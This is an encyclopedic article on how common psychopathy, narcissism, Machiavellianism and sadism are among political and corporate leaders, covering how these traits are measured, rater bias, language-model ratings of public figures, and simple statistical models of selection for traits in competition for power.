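# Dark personality traits among political and corporate leaders

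## The four traits and the question about leaders

Dark personality traits are lasting dispositions to exploit other people, disregard harm to them, or enjoy it. Psychologists have named many such traits, but four have drawn most of the attention: psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism. Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams coined the term "dark triad" for the first three in 2002. With sadism added, the set is called the "dark tetrad". People have long suspected that these traits are more common among political and corporate leaders than among other people. Whether they are, and why, is partly a question for personality psychology and partly one for political science.

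How common dark traits are among leaders matters because a leader's character affects far more people than a private person's does. A callous head of government, for example, commands an army. Some writers, including David Althaus and Tobias Baumann in a 2020 essay, worry most about power that is unusually concentrated or hard to take away. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good), applies this worry to whoever comes to control very advanced AI. It defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, other people's well-being, and the word is a convenient one for strongly elevated dark traits in general. The essay argues that the risk would be real even if powerful people were only as malevolent as everyone else, and that they are probably more so.

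### What the four words mean

Psychopathy combines callousness, manipulation and shallow emotion, and most scales also include impulsive or antisocial conduct. An example would be a chief executive who promises workers that their jobs are safe while planning to close the plant, closes it a week later, and feels nothing about the promise or the people.

Researchers disagree about what else belongs in the concept. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues compare four leading models in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (2022). Robert Hare's model, the basis of the widely used Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), gives considerable weight to crime and a deviant way of life. Two newer models treat crime as a possible consequence of psychopathy rather than part of its definition, but they include some useful qualities, such as fearlessness and calm under stress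 (often called boldness). If the plant-closing executive has never broken the law and never loses his nerve, he could score high on one scale and unremarkably on another.

Narcissism here means the grandiose kind, which combines an inflated view of oneself with a sense of entitlement and a wish for admiration and dominance. There is also a vulnerable kind, marked by low self-esteem and envy. *What is malevolence?* gives the cult leader Amy Carlson as an example of a narcissistic leader. She usually believed that she was the incarnation of a deity, "Mother God", but at least twice, once in tears in front of her followers, she seems to have admitted that she was an ordinary human being. The essay takes these admissions as strong evidence that she was sincere the rest of the time, which means that a narcissistic leader may sincerely believe in his own greatness.

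The Machiavellian is cynical and calculating, and manipulates others for his own ends. An example would be a party official who befriends his rivals, keeps a private file of their indiscretions and uses it against them years later, just before a leadership vote. The same essay analyses a survey of more than 37,000 people from over thirty countries, in which 14.5 per cent strongly agreed that it is wise to keep track of information to use against people later.

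Sadism is the enjoyment of other people's suffering, rather than indifference to it. A sadistic minister might humiliate an aide by making him read his own failed report aloud to a full room, and prolong the scene only because he enjoys watching. The psychopathic executive would not do this, because he would gain nothing from it. In the survey just mentioned, nearly 17 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. That is surprisingly high, but a single item is a poor measure of a trait, and some of those people were perhaps thinking of one particular enemy.

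A leader with dark traits can still sincerely believe in a cause. *What is malevolence?* concludes that Stalin probably had elevated dark traits, but notes that he repeatedly risked prison and his life for communism. A politician's willingness to sacrifice for an ideal is therefore weak evidence about how he will treat people who get in his way.

### Why the traits go together

People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. The most developed explanation comes from Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler, who proposed in 2018 that all dark traits grow out of one underlying disposition, the "dark factor of personality", or D. People high in D pursue their own benefit while disregarding, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, and they hold beliefs that justify doing so. The benefit can be money, status, pleasure or a feeling of superiority. To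 justify the harm, they may believe that they are entitled to more than others, that the world is a competitive jungle, or that stupid people deserve to be exploited.

The idea of a common core is modelled on the general factor of intelligence, which psychologists inferred from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. On this view, each dark trait combines the common core with features of its own. Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, suggest that psychopathic people hardly notice the harm they do, Machiavellians notice it but do not care, and sadists see it as a benefit in itself. Some traits also include qualities unrelated to harming others, such as an assertive, outgoing drive in narcissism and poor self-control in psychopathy.

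The evidence for D comes from the bifactor model, a statistical technique that separates what people's answers to all the questionnaire items have in common from what is specific to the items for each trait. Moshagen and colleagues report one common factor across nine dark traits. People's rank order on this factor stayed much the same over four years, and their scores on it predicted their behavior. Adding the individual traits rarely improved the prediction. D scores also predicted people's scores on the individual traits four years later, often about as well as their earlier scores on those same traits did.

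The traits therefore share a statistical core, but it is less clear what that core consists of, because several descriptions fit the same correlations. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* (2026) mentions researchers who think that low Honesty-Humility, one of six broad dimensions in the HEXACO model, explains the core better than D does, and others who say the same of low Agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" dimensions. *Empathy at the Heart of Darkness* adds a lack of empathy as another candidate. Researchers also disagree about how distinct the traits are. Some hold that psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism are the same thing in ordinary populations, a view that Paulhus Lab's *Dark Personalities* rejects. Others, according to *The Dark Cube*, would group psychopathy and Machiavellianism as a "dark dyad" and keep narcissism separate.

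The doubt about narcissism matters most for research on leaders. In *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core*, Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023) estimated the core from sixteen trait scales completed by 1,676 members of a German online panel. They then estimated it again from each of the 63,002 possible sets of two to eleven traits and compared the results with the full core. The core estimated from the dark triad traits correlated at .85 with the full core. Adding sadism to form the dark tetrad left the correlation at .85, while the typical set of four traits reached .90. Horsten and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the narcissism scale, which mostly measures the pursuit of admiration. A scale that also covered narcissistic rivalry (wanting one's competitors to fail, for instance) did somewhat better.

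Two of these three researchers also helped develop the D theory, and a critic could reply that their choice of sixteen scales determines what counts as the "full" core. Still, it seems right that higher narcissism among leaders does not by itself mean greater malevolence. A group of leaders can score well above the population on a narcissism scale because its members are confident, outgoing and fond of applause, without being more willing than other people to do harm.

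### Traits, cut-offs and what "more common" means

Everyone has some amount of each trait. Researchers have found no natural gap in the scores that separates psychopaths from everyone else, so "a psychopath" is shorthand for a person who scores above a chosen cut-off. On the PCL-R, which a trained rater scores from 0 to 40, researchers usually set the cut-off at 30, and some use 25 to identify possible or milder cases.

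The choice of instrument and definition greatly affects estimates of prevalence. An earlier meta-analysis by some of the same Spanish team put the prevalence of psychopathy in the general population at 4.5 per cent across all instruments, but at 1.2 per cent in studies that used the PCL-R. In their 2022 study, Sanz-García and colleagues applied six definitions to the questionnaire answers of 682 Spanish adults. They counted a trait as present when a person scored at least one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) from the average in the relevant direction. Most of the definitions required three quarters of the listed traits for clinical psychopathy and three fifths for subclinical psychopathy. The results were around 0.55 per cent for clinical and 1.65 per cent for subclinical psychopathy, so a modestly lower threshold tripled the estimate. These percentages are not reliable to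 the second decimal place, because they amount to about four and eleven people, and psychology students had recruited the sample from their own relatives and friends.

Estimates of how common narcissistic personality disorder is depend heavily on the diagnostic rule. *What is malevolence?* discusses interviews with 43,093 American adults, 6.2 per cent of whom had the disorder if at least one of their symptoms had to cause trouble in their social or working life. In the same interviews, the figure was 1.0 per cent if every symptom counted towards the diagnosis had to cause distress or impairment. The stricter rule can exclude leaders whose grandiosity has brought them promotions and no distress or impairment.

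Research on dark traits is largely about people whose dark personalities are too mild to bring them to the attention of a clinic or a court. *Toward a Taxonomy of Dark Personalities* (Paulhus, 2014) describes such people as getting along in everyday life and sometimes flourishing at work.

Because the traits are continuous, the claim that they are "overrepresented" among leaders can mean either that leaders score higher on average or that a larger share of them have extreme scores. A hypothetical example shows how a modest difference in the average can produce a much larger difference in the share of extreme scores. Suppose that a trait follows the bell curve and that the cut-off for an extreme score is two standard deviations above the population average, so that 2.3 per cent of people exceed it. If leaders' scores followed the same curve shifted up by half a standard deviation, the typical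 leader would score higher than about 69 per cent of the population, which colleagues might never notice. But 6.7 per cent of leaders would exceed the cut-off, almost three times the share in the population.

The same 6.7 per cent could also arise if leaders matched the general population except that about one in twenty-two had been replaced by somebody from the extreme group. The leaders' average would then rise by only a tenth of a standard deviation. A study comparing the average score of a hundred leaders with the population's would probably find no difference, although the extreme group's share had nearly tripled.

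Ratios between leaders and the population are slippery for a related reason. In the first case, where every leader moves up by half a standard deviation, a cut-off at three standard deviations in place of two makes extreme leaders between four and five times as common as extreme people in general, with no change in anyone's personality. A headline that psychopaths are so many times more frequent among executives has no definite meaning until the reader knows where the researchers drew the line. (Real scores on dark traits tend to bunch at the low end and do not follow the bell curve closely, so the exact multiples above are only illustrations.)

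### Four ways to get a dark leader

If a careful study finds that the holders of some office score higher on dark traits than the public, there are at least four possible explanations. People with dark traits may seek power more often, be more likely to win it when they try, or keep it longer once in office. Or power may have changed people who were much like anyone else before they took office.

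The explanations can all be true at once, and their effects can offset each other. If many people with dark personalities run for office but voters recognize and reject most of them, the people in office may look entirely normal. We could then learn little about who seeks office by studying those who hold it. How much each explanation contributes presumably differs between settings. *What is malevolence?* warns that its prevalence figures come mostly from Western democracies, and that a regime such as North Korea's might select for malevolence so strongly that the share in the general population hardly matters.

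A survey of sitting leaders is the easiest study to run, but it cannot separate the four. To find out whether dark personalities seek power more, researchers need to score a whole group before anyone in it has applied for anything, such as one year's recruits to a large firm, and then track who applies for promotion. Questionnaires about ambition are a weaker substitute. The essay cites a 2019 study by Houston in which all four traits, especially narcissism and psychopathy, were associated with a stronger motivation to gain power. But many people who would like power never run for office.

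To test whether people who score high on these traits win more often, a study should compare successful and unsuccessful candidates for the same post, using trait scores measured before the result. Comparing winners with the general public does not separate wanting power from succeeding in getting it.

A survey of current leaders overrepresents those who stay in office longer. If equal numbers of dark and ordinary leaders take office every year, but the dark ones last eight years and the ordinary ones four, a survey will eventually find two dark leaders for every ordinary one, even though neither kind is better at gaining office. Only records that follow leaders from their first day to their last can show that the difference comes from time in office. According to the essay, there isn't much direct evidence on whether malevolent people hold on to power longer.

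The claim that power changes people is the hardest of the four to establish. Researchers must measure the same people before and after their appointment and compare them with similar people who did not get the job, since ambitious people may change with age whether or not they succeed. Experimenters can also assign power at random in a laboratory, which shows cause and effect, but only for small amounts of power held for an hour or so. Even when leaders do behave differently after their appointment, raters may mistake new opportunities for a change in character, because a chief executive has chances to be ruthless that a department head never had.

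The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Term limits would help if people with dark personalities stay in office longer. But if holding office makes leaders' personalities darker, selecting candidates more carefully would not help, because the next officeholder would change in the same way. Most of these comparisons depend on trait scores collected before anyone knew who would rise to power, and few future presidents or dictators ever completed a personality questionnaire.

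## How the personality of leaders is measured

Heads of government and chief executives seldom agree to fill in a personality questionnaire, so most of what psychologists report about them comes from other people's judgments. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 studies of dark traits in politicians. In 32 of them, observers rated the politicians from a distance. Politicians themselves took part in only seven.

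### Self-report questionnaires

A typical questionnaire for the dark triad is the Short Dark Triad, which Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus published in 2014. It has 27 statements, nine for each trait, and people mark how far they agree with each on a scale from 1 to 5. One Machiavellianism statement is about keeping track of information to use against people later. A person's score for each trait is the average of their nine answers. The Dirty Dozen, a questionnaire often used in research on politicians, has only four statements per trait.

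Other questionnaires measure only psychopathy, and they differ in which traits they count as psychopathic. The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (LSRP) separates a callous, manipulative part, called primary psychopathy, from an impulsive part. Hare's Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (SRP) has four parts: manipulation, lack of feeling, an erratic lifestyle and antisocial conduct. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised (PPI-R) also includes boldness, which it calls fearless dominance, so an executive's steady nerves while closing a plant would raise his score on the PPI-R but not on the LSRP.

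Getting leaders to answer personality surveys at all is probably a bigger problem than dishonesty. Manipulative people may lie, but they have little reason to in an anonymous survey, and many people do admit to ugly attitudes. Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025), in *Measuring Politicians’ Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis*, point out that few politicians respond to surveys, that those who do may be unusual, and that researchers tend to use very short scales to save politicians' time. Jürgen Maier and colleagues, for example, built a six-statement scale for politicians that covers narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and spitefulness. In the largest such study, according to Smith and colleagues, 2,328 candidates in German state elections answered questions about their dark traits. However, one or two statements per trait cannot separate a bold candidate from a mean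 one, and candidates for a state parliament are far from exceptionally powerful.

### The Psychopathy Checklist

For the PCL-R, a trained rater interviews the person at length, reads their files, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2. The rater therefore does not rely on the person's own word. If a manager says he left his last job to spend time with his family, for example, the rater can check the files for a dismissal letter. A shorter screening version, the PCL:SV, has 12 items and does not require the files.

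Hare developed the Psychopathy Checklist in prisons, so some of its items fit leaders poorly. Three of them are juvenile delinquency, revocation of parole and criminal versatility (having committed many kinds of crime). A senator with a clean record scores zero on all three. Unless the rater omits them as inapplicable, the senator needs 30 of the remaining 34 points to reach the usual cut-off. A leader who exploits people legally could therefore be thoroughly callous and still score below it.

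Trained raters can also be swayed by the side that hires them. In a 2013 experiment, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid about a hundred forensic experts to score the same case files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher PCL-R scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. But the main obstacle to assessing leaders this way is access, since no sitting president is going to hand over his files and sit for a psychopathy interview.

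### How the instrument changes the answer

Researchers have turned scores on these instruments into a count of "psychopaths" in several ways:

| Instrument | Source of the score | Cut-offs in use |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | Trained rater, 0 to 40 | 30; 25 for milder cases |
| PCL:SV | Trained rater, 0 to 24 | 18; 13 for milder cases |
| LSRP | Self-report | At least 3 out of 4 on half of the 16 primary items; or T above 70 |
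| SRP | Self-report | T above 70 |
| PPI-R | Self-report | T of 65 or more |

A T-score shows where someone stands relative to a reference group, whose average is set at 50 and standard deviation at 10. A T-score of 65 is thus one and a half standard deviations above average, and 70 is two. If scores follow the bell curve, about 6.7 per cent of the reference group will score above 65 and about 2.3 per cent above 70, whatever the questionnaire measures.

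A researcher who chooses 65 as the cut-off decides in advance that about one in fifteen people in the reference group is a psychopath. Sanz-García and colleagues object to this procedure in their Spanish study, and add that nobody has validated a cut-off for either the PPI-R or the LSRP. The LSRP rule seems particularly loose, since mild agreement with eight statements, half of the primary items, is enough to meet it.

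These choices have a large effect on the estimated rate of psychopathy. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021), by Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, is the source of the earlier figures of 4.5 per cent overall and 1.2 per cent with the PCL-R. It combined 15 studies with 16 samples and 11,497 people, none of them drawn from prisons or clinics. Rates in individual samples ranged from zero to 21 per cent. Studies that used neither the PCL-R nor its screening version gave a rate of 5.4 per cent.

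The rate also varied with the type of sample: it was 1.9 per cent in community samples, 8.1 per cent among university students and higher still in a few organisations. When Sanz-García and colleagues took the type of sample into account, the effect of the instrument fell just short of statistical significance. With so few studies, one cannot say how much of the gap comes from the instrument and how much from the type of sample. The margins of error are also wide, running from zero to 3.7 per cent for the 1.2 per cent estimate. The true figure for ordinary adults under a strict definition may be lower still. The team's later paper averages three community studies that used the PCL-R or the PCL:SV with the full cut-off, and gives a rate of 0.27 per cent.

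Comparisons between leaders and the public should use the same scale and cut-off for both groups. Suppose 12 per cent of a group of managers score 65 or more on the PPI-R. Compared with the 1.2 per cent found in the public with the PCL-R, psychopathy would look ten times as common among managers. But 6.7 per cent of the public would be expected to score 65 or more on the PPI-R, which makes it less than twice as common among managers.

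### Ratings by colleagues

People who work under a leader see things that the leader would not report. Some researchers therefore give the questionnaire to subordinates or peers. One example is the B-Scan 360, on which employees rate how manipulative, callous, unreliable and intimidating their supervisor is. The score is usually the average over several raters, so that one person's grudge counts for less.

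Averaging several people's ratings does not remove an error they all share. If a boss has just cut everyone's bonus, the whole team may rate him as callous, whether or not he is. Superiors and subordinates may also rate a skilled manipulator quite differently, because he charms the people who can promote him and makes less effort with the rest. A study that asks only superiors could therefore miss his manipulativeness.

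Colleague ratings are especially hard to interpret when the same people also rate how well the leader performs. Employees who dislike their boss tend to rate him as both cruel and incompetent, so the two ratings will correlate even if cruelty has no effect on performance. Researchers can reduce this problem by taking the trait ratings from one group and the performance figures from a different source.

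### Photographs, pay and pronouns

Chief executives of large companies rarely fill in questionnaires, but they leave many records that researchers can study. In 2007, Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick used such records to estimate the narcissism of 111 chief executives in the American computer industry. They looked at how prominent the executive's photograph was in the annual report, how often company press releases mentioned him, how often he said "I" and "me" rather than "we" and "us" in interviews, and how far his pay exceeded that of the next-best-paid executive. They combined these indicators into one index because they reasoned that a narcissistic executive would show signs of the trait in many places.

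Each indicator could reflect something other than narcissism. A communications department may have chosen the photograph. A founder may get more press because journalists find founders interesting, and his pay depends on the board. The indicators tend to go together, which is some evidence of a common cause, but that cause could be the executive's power over the company rather than his personality. That possibility makes the indicators hard to use in research on whether power and narcissism go together.

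Pronoun counts are a weak measure of narcissism. In 2015, Angela Carey and colleagues compared narcissism questionnaires with the speech and writing of more than 4,800 people and found almost no link between narcissism and how often people used "I". Smith and colleagues also warn that pronoun counts can be inaccurate. They describe a study that used pronoun counts to conclude that American presidents are more narcissistic than Australian prime ministers. The difference in pronouns may reflect the office rather than the person, because a prime minister speaks for a cabinet and a president heads the executive alone.

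Even if the index works, it measures mostly the attention-seeking side of narcissism, which is a poor guide to malevolence.

Later researchers have tried to measure executives' personalities more directly. Oleg Petrenko and colleagues (2016) had raters watch video clips of chief executives and complete a narcissism questionnaire about them. Joseph Harrison and colleagues (2019) trained software to estimate the Big Five traits from what executives said, using ratings of videos as the standard. Neither method relies on annual reports, but both depend on how executives come across in public, often after extensive coaching.

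### Ratings by experts

Researchers usually assess presidents, dictators and candidates by asking for ratings from people who know them through records or public conduct. Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer asked biographers and other specialists to complete Big Five questionnaires about American presidents. Other researchers later calculated psychopathy and narcissism scores from the answers. For psychopathy, a formula combines ratings of traits such as deceitfulness, immodesty and calmness under pressure, based on how Big Five traits relate to psychopathy in ordinary people. Raters therefore don't have to consider the loaded question of whether a president was psychopathic, but the scores depend on the formula as well as on their ratings.

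Experts can also rate living candidates. Jarrett (2016) describes how ten specialists in the HEXACO model completed a 100-item profile of Hillary Clinton and another of Donald Trump before that year's election. The specialists rated both low on Honesty-Humility, and according to Smith and colleagues the ratings put Trump at the 0.2nd percentile. Such percentiles are less exact than they look, because the norms usually come from people describing themselves or somebody they know well, while the specialists were describing people they had mostly seen on television.

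Birkenmaier and Lechner use a model from the psychology of perception to explain why a politician's character is generally hard to judge. Observers see only cues to it, such as statements and gestures. These cues depend partly on character and partly on the image the politician wants to project, and nobody can determine the share of each. A candidate who promises to crush his enemies may be vindictive, or he may be saying what polls suggest voters want to hear. Biographers of dead presidents can at least draw on private letters and the testimony of former aides.

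### The raters' politics

Experts have political preferences too, which may affect how they rate leaders. In *Perceived personality and campaign style of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump* (2018), Alessandro Nai and Jürgen Maier reported ratings by 75 specialists in American politics, who saw Clinton as average on the dark triad and Trump as very high on it. In *Personality profiles of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump* (2018), Wright and Tomlinson had 354 Americans rate both candidates and found strong correlations between the raters' politics and their ratings. The experts' ratings of Trump resembled those of Clinton voters, but the experts, whom Wright and Tomlinson describe as left-wing, rated him as less agreeable and less conscientious than those voters did.

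That shows a gap between the experts and many voters, but not who was right. Experts might rate a politician harshly because they dislike him or because they have followed him more closely. One way to reduce this uncertainty is to look for points on which opposed raters agree. In *Dr. Jekyll or Mr. Hyde?* (Campbell, Hyatt and colleagues, 2018), Clinton voters and Trump voters agreed only modestly about Trump's personality overall, but both groups saw him as high in narcissism and psychopathy. Smith and colleagues describe a similar result from Fiala and colleagues (2020). Clinton voters' ratings put Trump in the 99th percentile for both narcissistic and sadistic personality, and his own voters' ratings put him in the 94th for narcissistic and the 98th for sadistic.

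Agreement between opponents is better evidence than agreement among allies, because Trump's voters had a motive to rate him favourably. But both groups were watching the same public performance, so their agreement is still only evidence of how people perceive his personality. The motive may also have been weaker than it seems, because supporters do not always regard these traits as faults. In the study by Campbell, Hyatt and colleagues, Trump voters thought his personality had helped him in the campaign and would help him in office, while Clinton voters expected it to hinder him as president.

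Democrats and Republicans differ widely in how they rate Trump on other traits. Nai and Maier surveyed a total of 6,000 Americans in four rounds between 2018 and 2020, and the University of Amsterdam's *Shifting public perceptions of Donald Trump's personality traits* (2020) reports that perceptions of him closely followed party preference. Smith and colleagues quote average Machiavellianism ratings from these surveys of 6.50 among strong Democrats and 3.80 among strong Republicans. The overall average therefore depends heavily on how many people from each party are on the panel.

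Nai and his colleagues have tried to correct for this in their expert surveys. *Ripping the public apart* used expert ratings of more than 90 candidates in 40 elections around the world. According to PsyPost's *Dark personalities in politicians may intensify partisan hatred*, the findings held when the team repeated the analysis with ratings adjusted for each expert's ideology. This is a sensible check, but it works best when a panel contains experts of varied views. If nearly all the specialists on a country lean the same way, the adjustment relies on guessing how the missing conservatives or socialists would have rated the candidates.

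Experts' political bias distorts comparisons between parties the most. If experts on the whole lean left, they will rate right-wing leaders higher on dark traits than left-wing ones even where there is no difference. Comparisons among leaders with similar politics should be less affected.

### The Goldwater rule

In 1964, the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office, as PoliticsHome's *A bunch of narcissistic, psychopathic, Machiavellians?* (2026) recounts. It printed replies, some of them lurid, from psychiatrists who had never met him. The American Psychiatric Association later adopted the Goldwater rule, which bars its members from commenting on a public figure's mental health unless they have examined the person and have consent.

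As Smith and colleagues interpret it, the rule covers only public statements by American psychiatrists about living people. So a political scientist can ask colleagues to rate a prime minister's modesty, and a historian can study Stalin, without breaking it.

Some psychologists, including Scott Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam, think the rule is out of date even for psychiatrists (cited in Nai, Martínez i Coma and Maier, 2019). They mainly argue that it overrates the interview. Decades of conduct and the accounts of people who know a person are harder to fake than answers in an hour-long interview, and research on personality assessment suggests that such information is often at least as accurate.

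Trait ratings are easier to defend than diagnoses made at a distance. A rating of high narcissism means only that the raters see more of the trait in a person than in most people. A diagnosis usually also requires distress or impairment, which outsiders are badly placed to judge. Researchers can also check ratings, for instance by comparing raters who know the leader in different ways. Those who work with named politicians know, though, that newspapers tend to drop the distinction between a rating and a diagnosis, turning "rated high in psychopathy" into "psychopath".

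### Scores from language models

Language models have made it very easy to rate public figures. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures’ personalities*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) had ChatGPT-4 complete a ten-item Big Five questionnaire about 226 famous people. Its scores correlated with the average ratings of 600 human judges at .76 to .87, depending on the trait. A single human judge's ratings correlated less strongly with that average, at .56 to .66.

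The prompt, however, asked how far "most people" would agree with each description, so the test measured reputation. Reputation depends partly on how much a person is liked. *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) had earlier predicted the same human ratings from the way the older model GPT-3 represents each person's name. The predictions correlated with the ratings at between .78 and .88, and at between .53 and .70 after controlling for likability and demographics. The influence of likability could be a serious problem for measuring dark traits, since people readily believe bad things about someone they dislike.

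Scoring what leaders say, without their names attached, avoids some of these problems. Birkenmaier and Lechner took interviews, speeches and Facebook posts by 46 leading German politicians and looked for sentences that conveyed a will to take control or compassion for others. Trained human coders agreed only moderately on which sentences did so, and found neither in about nine sentences out of ten. The best language model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.77 against the human coding on a measure where 1 is perfect. In *Populism Meets AI* (2025), language models matched expert coders in rating how populist a leader's speech was.

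None of these researchers scored dark traits, and populism is a property of a speech rather than of a person. A speechwriter may also have written most of the speech. Newer models will probably match human readers more closely, but those readers may still be wrong about the leader. To check, researchers would need to compare the text scores with better evidence of leaders' character, such as sealed questionnaires or later testimony from their staff.

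## How competition for power can raise the share of people with a trait

A trait that gives people only a slight advantage in getting to the top can still become much more common among leaders than in the population. How much more common depends on the size of the advantage and on how few people reach the top. A simple statistical model can quantify this effect, and it works the same way for callousness as for height or patience.

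### A single contest

Suppose everyone has two scores. T measures how much of the trait a person has. S measures success in the competition for power and sums up everything that affects it, including talent, family connections and luck. Both scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is r. If r is .16, people one standard deviation above average on the trait are, on average, .16 standard deviations above average on success.

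The people with the highest success scores become leaders. Call their fraction of the population p, and the success score they have to exceed s. The leaders' average success score is then φ(s)/p, where φ(s) is the height of the bell curve at s. Since people's trait scores are on average r times their success scores, the leaders' average trait score is

r × φ(s) / p

For the top 1 per cent, s is 2.33 and the height of the curve there is .0267, so the leaders' average success score is 2.67. With r at .16, their average trait score is .43. For the top one in a million, s is 4.75, the average success score is 4.95 and the average trait score is .79.

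The next step is to find the share of leaders with extreme trait scores. Let "extreme" mean the top 1 per cent of the population, or a trait score above 2.33. The leaders' trait scores form very nearly a bell curve of their own, centred on their higher average and slightly narrower than the population's. For the one-in-a-million leaders, the average is .79 and the standard deviation .99, so the cut-off of 2.33 is 1.55 standard deviations above their average. About 6 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The same calculation for other values gives these shares:

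| Correlation between trait and success | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| .07 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| .16 | 1.9% | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| .30 | 3.1% | 5.6% | 19% |

The first correlation is about the size that researchers have found between psychopathy and becoming a leader, and the second is about the size they have found for narcissism. The third is hypothetical.

A weak correlation therefore matters little for middle managers, who might be the top tenth of a workforce. With r at .16, 1.9 per cent of them would have extreme scores, compared with 1 per cent of the population, and a survey would need to cover a thousand managers or more to detect the difference reliably. Among heads of state, the same correlation makes extreme scorers about six times as common as in the population. If one person in a hundred million gets the job, nearly 8 per cent of those who hold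 it would have extreme scores.

Even then, more than nine in ten heads of state would not have extreme scores. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) illustrates the general point with basketball. Height helps players a great deal, but many thousands of American men who are taller than the average professional player do not play professionally. Similarly, almost no one with an extreme dark trait will ever hold high office.

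### Several rounds of competition

Most leaders reach the top in stages, by applying for a post, winning promotions and then surviving in office. Suppose there are three rounds, one person in a hundred gets through each, and the trait helps equally in all of them, with r at .16. If luck in each round is independent, the share of extreme scorers rises to 2.7 per cent after the first round, 6.5 per cent after the second and about 13 per cent after the third. That is more than double the share produced by a single contest that also selects one person in a million. A person without the trait can win one contest by being very lucky but is unlikely to be that lucky three times, whereas the trait helps in every round.

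This result depends on the rounds being separate tests. If the same talents and connections decide all three, the later rounds mostly repeat the first and the share stays closer to 6 per cent. Real careers presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

In *Simulating Gender Stratification*, Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) simulated this kind of process to study why few women reach the top of companies. Evaluations in their artificial companies were slightly biased against women. The largest company had seven levels, with 20,160 managers at the bottom and one chief executive. Women kept more of the upper posts in the smaller companies, partly because reaching the top took fewer competitions. If a dark trait gives people a similar small advantage, it should be most concentrated at the top of tall hierarchies.

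However, small advantages don't always add up this way. In *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) repeated an influential earlier simulation and found that the large gap at the top took decades of typical promotion cycles to appear. The gap also appeared only when people left the company at random and at a low, constant rate. When departures depended more on performance, the bias had less effect. A manipulative manager whose charm earns him good reviews may likewise lose his advantage if the company dismisses people whose projects fail.

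A trait can also help at one stage and hurt at another, and psychopathy may be an example. A meta-analysis of 92 samples (abstract reprinted by Medical Brief) found that psychopathic people were slightly more likely to become leaders or be seen as leaders, but slightly less effective in the role. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) looked at work performance more generally and linked both psychopathy and Machiavellianism to poorer performance. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer meta-analysis with a similar finding for psychopathy. *What is malevolence?* describes it as somewhat reassuring that callousness tends to come with impulsiveness, which probably makes it harder to gain and keep power.

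The result then depends on how selective each stage is. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred wins a post, with r at .16, and that half of the winners later lose it for poor performance, with r at −.16. The first stage raises the share of extreme scorers from 1 to 2.7 per cent, and the second lowers it only to 1.9 per cent. To bring the share back to about 1 per cent, the second stage would have to be as selective as the first, removing ninety-nine of every hundred winners. So if an office is much harder to get than to keep, a trait that helps people win it will be overrepresented among office-holders, even if it makes them worse at the job.

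### When a moderate amount works best

The model assumes that if some of a trait helps, more of it helps more, but this may be wrong for narcissism. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) analysed six samples totalling 1,713 American employees who had completed a 14-item narcissism scale and whose supervisors had rated their leadership. On average, people with moderate narcissism were rated higher than people with very little or a great deal of it.

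One proposed explanation for the curve is that narcissism shows up as different behavior at different levels. Many people agree that they have an interesting mind, and those who did tended to get better leadership ratings. Fewer people agree that nobody ever got ahead by being modest, and those who did tended to get worse ratings. On this account, a little more narcissism adds useful confidence at the low end of the scale and harmful arrogance at the high end.

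A strong curve of this kind could raise the average while making extreme scorers rarer. Suppose that leaders' average trait score is half a standard deviation above the population's, but that their scores vary less, with a standard deviation 0.7 times the population's. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of leaders would then score above the cut-off for the population's top 1 per cent. It would be accurate to say that leaders are on average more narcissistic than the public, even though extreme narcissists would be about half as common among them.

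The curve that Grijalva and colleagues found is much weaker than that. It bent in the expected direction in all six samples, but the bend was statistically significant in only two. If narcissism scores are normally distributed, the average bend implies that someone at the cut-off for the top 1 per cent would be rated a little under a quarter of a standard deviation below someone with average narcissism. The ratings also measured how well people led, and a candidate can win a post without being good at the job. This evidence therefore doesn't show that competition for high office filters out extreme narcissists.

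### Where the model breaks down

Real scores on dark traits bunch at the low end. This skew would not change the table if success depended on people's rank on the trait, because the shape of the distribution doesn't affect rank. But success may depend on the raw score, and then the skew would give the highest scorers a larger advantage. On a strongly skewed curve (the exponential distribution), the top 1 per cent starts 3.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with 2.33 on a normal curve. With r at .16, people in this group would make up about 5.5 per cent of the top 1 per cent on success, rather than 2.7 per cent.

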